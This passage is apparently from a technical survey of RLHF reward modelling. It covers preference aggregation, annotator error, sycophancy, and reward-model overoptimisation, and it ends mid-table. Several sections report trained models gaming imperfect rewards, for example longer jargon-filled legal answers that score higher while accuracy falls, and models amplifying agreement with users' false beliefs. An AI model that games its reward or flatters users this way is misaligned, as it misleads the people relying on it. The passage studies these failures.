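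The logistic curve causes this loss because it flattens at large gaps. If win probability rose in a straight line with the reward gap, the pooled win rate would reveal the average gap exactly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called *distortion*, the average utility of the best policy divided by that of the learned one, in the worst case. Let M be the largest log-odds that any person can have for a choice. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

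(M/2) · (1 + e^(−M)) / (1 − e^(−M))

For M = 1 this is 1.08, and for M = 5 it is 2.5. Pooling weak preferences therefore loses almost nothing, but with strong ones, the best policy for some populations is at least two and a half times as good as the learned one. For RLHF under a limit on KL divergence, distortion can grow exponentially with M. These are worst cases and don't show how often ordinary users come close to them.

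One person can also have several conflicting aims. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes someone deciding how a self-driving car should behave, who wants to save as many people as possible and also to protect family. This person may have no settled answer when the choice is between 1,000 strangers and their mother. They may also have no answer when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, because nothing is at stake, but a forced choice records a winner in both cases.

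Flanigan and Si prove that models with one score and random noise are exactly right in a special case of their framework. It requires that all the person's aims combine into a single score difference, that indecision show up only as noise between the two answers, and that each aim apply to one case at a time. Someone who wants a car's rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately can't apply that aim to single collisions, because the answer for each depends on what the rule does in all the others. Flanigan and Si also prove that some aims of this kind can't even be detected from comparisons of single cases.

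### Models without a single score

The most direct alternative is a model that scores pairs instead of responses. *General preference models*, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes, give each response a list of numbers, or vector, v(y), and compute

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

where the matrix W makes s(y′, y) equal to −s(y, y′). To represent the 70% cycle, place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and let s be proportional to the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. Each step from A to B, B to C and C to A is 120 degrees, so all three log-odds are equal and positive. The cost is that a response no longer has a score of its own, which a developer would need for best-of-N sampling or for a threshold. The extra flexibility also needs data to pay for it. On unseen Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that models with this kind of freedom improved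 the loss by at most 0.02%, and that they did worse on pairs of chatbots they had not seen compared.

A policy trained on such a model needs a different goal, since there is no reward to maximise. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against any other policy's. In the 70% cycle, that policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. In the example where B had the highest Bradley–Terry score, it always chooses A, which beats both of the others. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is about M/2, close to the lowest possible, even with a KL limit. But the method still lacks information about how strong preferences are, so when 60% of people slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, it also chooses A every time. Training is also harder, because the policy has to improve against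 a changing opponent.

Another option is to keep scores but predict a distribution of them for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. When they ranked responses by the average of the predicted distribution instead, the rate was 32%. When they used the distribution's 1st percentile, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

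The distribution also showed that the data was missing information. The response itself explained 41% of the variation in scores when helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were combined, but 63% for helpfulness alone and 53% for harmlessness alone. Ranking responses by their lowest plausible score makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger. It would work poorly for advice about the Pell Grant, which a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes. Scores for that advice are also widely spread, so this ranking would push it even lower.

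Personalised rewards address that case by giving each person, or each type of person, a separate reward. This requires knowing who made each comparison, or having enough information to infer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent. But in the full rankings B never comes first, whereas indifferent annotators would put it first a third of the time.

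Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human choices about the runaway car. In the largest component, with 59% of the comparisons, the choices protected children and pregnant women. In the second, with 26%, they protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A third component had the remaining 15%. Because these are shares of comparisons, one person could have contributed to several components. A developer who finds such groups still has to decide how a chatbot should answer when the user's group is unknown.

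Flanigan and Si propose an easier change: letting annotators say that they cannot decide. In their simulations, this option greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities. The Bradley–Terry ranking loss has no term for such an answer, so the developer would also have to change the model.

### The case for keeping one score

The best argument for the single score is that the measured violations cause little error on average. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for related chatbots, the average chatbot moved by 2.2 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, which changes the predicted win rate in an even match by about 0.3 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated chatbots. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compared Bradley–Terry scores with the raw win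 rate of each pair, which can represent any cycle. The scores predicted unseen comparisons no worse than the win rates did, at least after the paper's method had trimmed the data. Estimating one score per item pools evidence from many pairs, and with limited data this benefit can outweigh the error from a slightly wrong model.

This defence concerns how well scores predict choices, but scores can predict a pooled population's choices perfectly and still rank the responses in the opposite order to their average utility. Preferences between only two responses can't form a loop, so one reward gap always fits the win rate exactly. When 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 10, a fitted gap of 0.34 in A's favour reproduces A's 58.5% win rate. No test of fit would find a problem, although B is better on average.

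## What the recovered score measures

A score that fits annotators' choices perfectly may not measure what they value, even when they all want the same thing, because most of them may make the same mistake. Mistakes that differ between annotators behave like choice noise and mostly cancel, but a shared mistake moves the log-odds just as a shared value would, so it becomes part of the score.

### An error that most annotators miss

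Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much melatonin to take for jet lag. One answer is clumsy but correct. The other reads better but gives a dose ten times too high. All the annotators care equally about good writing and correct doses. Those who overlook the wrong dose value the fluent answer 1 point above the clumsy one, and those who notice it value the fluent answer 2 points below. If only 20% notice, the fluent answer wins with probability

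0.8 · σ(1) + 0.2 · σ(−2) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.609

The log-odds are 0.44, so the reward model scores the fluent answer 0.44 higher than the clumsy one, although every annotator would probably choose the clumsy one after checking the dose. With 10,000 comparisons, the developer would know this gap to within about 0.04, but the gap would still have the wrong sign. The clumsy but correct answer gets the higher score only if more than 38% of annotators notice the error in the fluent one.

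The mistake also affects other responses because the reward model scores them all with the same weights. When pairs differ by the same amount in fluency but contain no errors, the same annotators' rankings produce a score gap of 1. The reward model therefore learns to subtract 0.56 for a wrong dose, whereas a careful reader would subtract 3. A policy trained on this reward gets a higher score by giving a wrong dose whenever doing so adds 0.6 points for fluency.

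The attention model of Xing covers such cases once it includes a default habit h:

log-odds of A over B = h + a · (r*_A − r*_B)

Here r* is the score a person would give after weighing everything relevant, and a is the attention multiplier, which is small when a difference is hard to notice. The habit h covers whatever sways the choice regardless of reward, such as a liking for the first answer or for a familiar format. Very different combinations produce the fluent answer's 60.9% win rate:

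| True reward gap, fluent minus clumsy | Attention a | Habit h | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.44 | 0.44 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity is complete. For any choice of rewards and multipliers, the formula reproduces every win probability exactly if h for each pair equals the observed log-odds minus a times the reward gap. More comparisons only measure the same log-odds more precisely, and a larger network only fits them more closely, so neither can separate reward from attention and habit.

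The proof is short because it allows a separate habit for every pair, which can explain any result. If habits are ruled out altogether, the better response in each pair is the one that wins more often. The win rate still doesn't show how much better it is, because a small difference that everyone notices and a large one that few notice can produce the same win rate.

A more realistic restriction is that each response has a fixed appeal b, so that h = b_A − b_B. If attention is equal on every pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the fitted score is a · r* + b, so consistency checks cannot detect the appeal.

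An even split can mean that the two answers are nearly equal in value, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and argues that the second is more dangerous in safety work, where a harmful flaw may be subtle. Hidden differences also take many more comparisons to detect. Suppose the true gap is 1, there is no habit, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong answer. Xing's lower bound is then four comparisons with full attention and 325 when a is 0.1.

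A developer can distinguish an answer whose error annotators missed from one that really is about as good as its competitor by changing how much annotators notice. If the interface highlighted every dose and 90% of annotators then spotted the error, the fluent answer's win rate would fall from 61% to 18%. The win rate of an answer that really was about as good would hardly change. This test requires knowing what to highlight, which is difficult when nobody has found the error yet.

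### How preference training amplifies agreement

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. It likely results from shared bias, because annotators may find agreement pleasant or hold the false belief themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes sycophancy worse.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose the reference model agrees with it in a share p of its responses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant. Let w₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and w₀ the average over correcting ones. Training then changes the share that agree by

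p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

Sycophancy rises exactly when w₁ is larger than w₀. If p is 30%, β is 1 and every agreeing response scores 1 point above every correcting one, the share of agreeing responses rises to 54%. With the same β and reward gap, a share of 1% rises only to 2.7%, so training adds little sycophancy if the reference model already gives the correct facts with high probability. When the KL penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward and falls if correcting ones do.

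That difference in average reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when the average log-odds of agreement winning are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the false belief is dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

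The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions with added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged an assistant's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each question, they sampled 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, choosing the best of N responses from another model made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The sign of the reward difference therefore matched the direction of the change, as the theory predicts.

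These experiments show that many reward models favour agreement on some prompts, but they don't trace the bias to annotators. The evidence about annotators comes from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. According to Shapira and colleagues, that work found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is more likely to hold the false belief.

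The proposed correction subtracts β·log(w₁/w₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever w₁ is larger. In the example, it subtracts 1 point, which returns the share of responses that agree to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the original trained policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model does. But the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, and the comparisons don't include that information.

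Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. But current AI judges have shared tendencies of their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reminded 13 AI judges which response they had chosen and then pressed them to switch. The median judge switched in 91.4% of trials. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time. AI judges and existing reward models chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did.

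### What an even split means

Even when annotators notice everything, an even split between A and B has several possible causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three: every annotator may choose at random on each occasion, half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to pick one. A developer might average out the random choices in the first case, give the two camps different chatbots in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

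In their model, Y is +1 when an annotator picks A and −1 when the annotator picks B. Each annotator has a stable tendency m, the average of Y over many imagined repetitions, which is 1 for someone who always picks A and 0 for someone who picks at random. Three numbers describe a pair: the average tendency μ, the variance V of the tendencies across annotators, and the share u of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. Ordinary comparisons determine only μ. V and u can take any values as long as u is at most 1 − |μ| and V is at most 1 − u − μ². For example, when the sleep plan wins 73% of the time, μ is 0.46 and V can be anything from 0 to 0.79.

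Asking the same annotators twice reveals V. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one annotator's two answers, then

V = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²

For a given annotator, the two answers are independent and each has mean m, so their product has mean m². Averaging over annotators gives E[m²], and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m. By the same identity, V/2 is the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts an earlier answer.

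| Cause of the even split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator changes answer | Chooses "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking annotators the same question more than once identifies the two camps, and letting them abstain separates those without a preference from those who choose at random. Neither method is enough alone. A large V doesn't prove that the camps have different values, because annotators who read the instructions differently will disagree just as persistently. V is also too high if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it.

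Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data. Repeated judgments from real people are scarce, but ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If each person had the same chance of picking the favoured response every time, that chance would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate of agreement was 73.9% for preferences that people had first called strong and 58.6% for slight ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Each person judged answers to personal queries that nobody else judged, so disagreement between annotators can't be measured and V remains unknown.

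### What other signals identify

Developers can also collect judgments of single responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model in which each response has a mean score r and a spread s, and judgments are normally distributed. Comparisons alone don't determine this model's zero point or unit.

Two *anchor questions* settle both. They ask whether a response is better than a low threshold t₁ and whether it is better than a high threshold t₂. If the shares answering yes are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where the cumulative normal curve reaches those shares, then

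s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent", a response that 90% of annotators call acceptable and 30% call excellent has a mean of 0.71 and a spread of 0.55. A response that 70% call acceptable and 50% call excellent has a mean of 1.00 and a spread of 1.91. The second response would win 56% of direct comparisons, but that win rate would not show how much more annotators disagree about it. Anchors also put different prompts on one scale if "acceptable" means the same on each. But they bring back the differences in leniency that comparisons remove, and in this model those differences would look like spread. Anchors also can't reveal an error that annotators overlook, because the same people would call the wrong melatonin dose acceptable.

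In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. On MultiPref, a public collection of human preferences with four judgments per pair, anchor labels raised a small model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from knowledge transferred from the stronger models that supplied the labels.

The time an annotator takes to choose is another clue to the size of a gap. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035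 bits about the size, which is small but far more than the choice carried.

Kaufmann and colleagues use such signals in a method called ResponseRank. They sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model so that faster choices get larger reward gaps. Sorting within one annotator's work avoids mistaking a quick reader for someone with strong preferences. The method needs only the order of the response times, and it reduces to the ordinary ranking loss when a sorted group contains only one comparison. Other measures of preference strength can replace response times.

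On MultiPref, response times worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in reasons and ratings. Using the annotators' stated preference strength ("slight" or "clear") improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test set, by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement was the most useful signal, and it roughly estimates the win probability, which can't be done with only one comparison per pair.

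None of these measures of strength distinguishes a strong preference from a widely shared mistake. An annotator who doesn't notice the wrong dose has no reason to hesitate before choosing the fluent answer. To find such errors, a developer needs information beyond the annotators' ordinary judgments, such as a checked fact or a second round of annotation with better tools.

### Whether there is a true reward to find

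A shared error counts as an error only if people have some true reward that their choices fail to express. Many papers assume this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), for example, starts from a "ground-truth reward function, from which preferences are generated". The best argument for treating the reward as real is that people revise their choices when they learn more. Someone who picked the fluent answer and then reads the correct dose on the packet will usually say that the first choice was wrong, not that their values have changed. Xing makes this idea precise by defining r* as the judgment a person would reach after weighing all the relevant evidence.

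The tilted bars offer some evidence that one quantity lies behind both choices and response times, because both depended on the same gap. But the experimenters created that gap, and the task had a right answer. For preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a real attitude should stay stable over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit with the person's related attitudes. They think preferences between two responses often meet this standard when one response is clearly better.

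On a second view, the reward is only a convenient summary of choices. Lambert describes preference models and reward functions as tools that different fields use to describe how good one action or state is relative to another. The argument for this view is that the method requires nothing more. The ranking loss uses only records of which response won each pair. Those records determine the probability that each response in a pair wins, and Pukdee and colleagues define that probability without assuming any underlying scores. A perfect fit need not involve a preference, as in their case where a strong model writes every winner and a weak one writes every loser.

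This view avoids claims about people's minds, but it gives no reason to train a policy on the summary. If the score stands only for past choices, a high score means only that people like these annotators would probably have chosen the response. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that reward and utility functions represent preferences poorly and cause confusion about what they represent. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may value apples more. But a utility function that gives one point to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to any other fits the behaviour equally well. Ruling out the second function requires an assumption about what people are like, and the summary view is meant to avoid such assumptions.

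The third view is that asking the question partly creates the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on 60 years of research in psychology and survey methods. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews, as if they had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B but rate B higher, or judge a treatment differently when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate" instead of a "90% survival rate". If both answers are sincere, there is no more reason to treat one as the true preference than the other.

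Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in two collections of ratings used in alignment research. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In the second, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Their ratings differed by at most 15 points out of 100 in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

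The researchers also examined 44 cases from the first collection in which a person had rated identical content differently, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real attitude. They chose those cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportion does not apply to ratings in general. These annotators also scored single responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct.

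In Wu's experiment, fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 trials the page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected, and in 91% of those trials they did not object. One participant praised the substitute for its "specific and accurate information". The experiment shows that people can give convincing reasons for a preference they never expressed, so written explanations are weak evidence of a settled preference. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after them. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such switches influenced what people chose later, and these are better evidence that the procedure can change a preference.

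A defender of the standard model can treat a preference that varies with context as noisy if the variation is random. On this view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. But when the wording or the order of the answers causes the variation, it biases every annotator who sees the same form in the same direction, and the score includes that bias as a habit, the h in Xing's formula.

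Repeating a comparison with different wording can distinguish these cases. If the win rate stays the same, it is reasonable to treat the score as an estimate of something people already have. If the win rate changes and annotators can say which version misled them, there is still a better judgment to aim for. If it changes and they stand by both answers, the score partly measures the developer's choice of wording. The evidence so far suggests that the result will depend on the question. People will probably judge a reply with a wrong melatonin dose consistently once they notice the error, but there may be no right rating for a reply to "Hello" until somebody asks for one.

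## Testing a learned reward without the true one

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. Its *accuracy* is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. The test is easy to run, but annotators sometimes pick the worse response, so even the true reward would not match some of the labels.

### The ceiling on agreement

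If every pair in the test set had a true reward gap of 1, the better response would win 73.1% of the comparisons. The true reward always ranks the better response higher, so it would match 73.1% of the labels, and no reward model could be expected to match more. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, its chance of matching the label falls from 73.1% to 26.9%, a loss of 46.2 percentage points. A model that matches 70% of the labels is 3.1 points below the maximum, so it ranks only about 7% of the pairs wrongly (3.1/46.2), even though it fails to match 30% of the labels.

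The gap in quality between two responses varies across real pairs. Sun and colleagues calculate the share of correct labels when the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and get 67.5% in their base case and 84.3% with ten times the variance. These figures are right if the variance is that of the gap. But the paper defines it as the variance in the quality of single responses, which doubles the variance of the gap and makes the correct figures 72.5% and 88.3%. Either way, the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach depends on how much the responses differ in quality, so 70% could be nearly perfect on one test set and mediocre on another.

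Accuracy had a similar ceiling in an experiment with a known reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses, adding Bradley–Terry noise. The noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, so even the reward model that produced them would have matched only 66.4%.

Collecting several labels per pair raises the ceiling on how accurately a reward model can predict held-out labels. With a reward gap of 1, the majority of five independent annotators picks the better response 87.5% of the time. Having people judge the same pairs twice helps to estimate the ceiling. The ten people who judged pairs again after three days repeated their choice 68% of the time, which suggests that no model could predict their choices with much more than 80% accuracy. Neither method reveals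 an error that most annotators share, because the held-out labels contain it too.

### From matching labels to ranking correctly

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels must also agree with the true order. Let ξ be the probability that an annotator picks the better response when the gap has a given size. Suppose the model matches at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15 and δ is below 1. Its average rate of disagreement is then at most δε, so the rate can reach ε for at most a share δ of the gaps. For the other gaps, the theorem guarantees that the model ranks pairs correctly with probability at least

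(1 − ε)·ξ² + ε·(1 − ξ)²

The condition requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels. In Sun and colleagues' base case, even the true reward would match only 72.5%. Reward models tested on real preference data also fall short. *R-Align* (2026), a study of generative reward models, reports accuracies of 73–76% on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, and the ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF reached 68% on helpfulness. The theorem therefore doesn't cover typical reward models.

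Meeting the condition would not help much either. Across all pairs, the model is guaranteed to rank at least a share of 1 − 4ε − κ − δ correctly, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators fall below a required level of reliability. Even if κ is zero, 95% agreement guarantees only that the model ranks at least 11% of pairs correctly, and the guarantee exceeds the 50% expected from chance only when agreement is above about 98.4%. At that level of agreement, annotators must also pick the better response at least 96.6% of the time on nearly every pair, which requires a reward gap of more than 3.3.

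If a reward model matches 95% of held-out labels, at least 95% of those labels must be correct, because the share of correct labels is the ceiling on agreement. At least 90% of the pairs must then have a correct label that the model matches, so the model ranks those pairs correctly. This assumes only that annotators are right at least half the time on every pair and that the model has not seen their labels. With 75% agreement, the same argument guarantees only 50%, so a developer also has to estimate the ceiling. The model's distance below the ceiling equals the average of 2ξ − 1 over all pairs, where ξ is the probability that an annotator labels the pair correctly and pairs the model ranks correctly count as zero. A model that reaches the ceiling can therefore be wrong only about pairs on which annotators split evenly.

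These conclusions apply to responses like the ones in the test set. Training a policy on the learned reward changes which responses the policy produces, and the reward model may be less accurate on the new ones.

### Experiments with a known truth

Researchers can test a learned reward by using a large reward model, the *gold model*, in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model, the *proxy*, learns from the labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and use the gold model to score the result.

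Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing and always recorded the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so there was no choice noise. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. This is *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formulas describe the change in gold score R:

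best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The gains fade sooner when β is larger. For best-of-N, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at 2.72 times that distance.

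Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on the training settings.

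Aouad and colleagues updated the experiment with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold score rose linearly with √(log M). This fit explained 97–99% of the variation when labels had no noise and about 95–96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. Both fits imply sharply diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

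They explain this with a model in which response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, where p is the fraction that are relevant. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2·log m) above average, so extra comparisons help slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, log(2pM) is about 6.4, and a KL divergence above that cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the KL budget no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a policy.

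Such experiments treat the gold model's scores as the true reward, so they cannot show what happens when the labels misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that different reward models make correlated errors, so results with a gold model may be a poor guide to results with people.

### Overoptimisation in recent training runs

The same pattern appears with rewards that don't come from comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions with rubric rewards. Its gold score on a test unlike its training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. A policy trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

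True performance can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a policy trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the KL divergence was only about 0.007, so a small divergence doesn't rule out overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

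*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, depending on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. A constant added to every score, for example, does no harm.

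### Why optimisation finds the errors

Some of the difference between the proxy score and the true reward is a selection effect. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals the true reward plus an independent error, with both following normal distributions. If both have a mean of zero, responses with a proxy score of s have an average true reward of

s · (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

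When the true reward and the error in the score have equal variances, a response that scores 4 has a true reward of only 2 on average, because error contributes as much to a high score as true reward does. A response that scores 6 has a true reward of 3 on average, so true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly.

A reversal can happen only if the proxy's errors are worse among the responses it scores highest. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to policies producing responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

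*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three responses. The reference model produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but C has a spurious feature that gives it the highest learned reward. Suppose the learned rewards are 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives:

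| KL coefficient β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves the true quality. As the penalty weakens, training replaces A with C, and the true quality falls below its starting point while the learned reward keeps rising.

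A held-out test would barely reveal the reward model's error. If a developer samples pairs of different responses from the reference model, 92% of them compare A with B, and the reward model ranks all of those correctly. After training with β = 0.02, nearly every pair of different responses sampled from the trained model compares A with C, which the reward model always misranks.

Comparing the new policy's responses would expose the mistake, which is why researchers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds of optimisation. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting a distance d into k rounds should add β·d·log k to the final gold score, provided α and β stay the same from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds on a simulated benchmark and found that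 overoptimisation tended to decrease as the reward models improved, but with some ways of starting the policy in each round, it did not recover from early overoptimisation. Changing the optimiser can also help. In an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold score eventually fell under PPO but rose throughout training with the paper's own method.

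### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. They measure the spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers a response's probability according to how far its score is from the policy's average, so when the variance is low, each update changes little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long.

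In their main experiment, the existing reward model ArmoRM supplied the true reward for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by compressing the differences between true rewards without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured:

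| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
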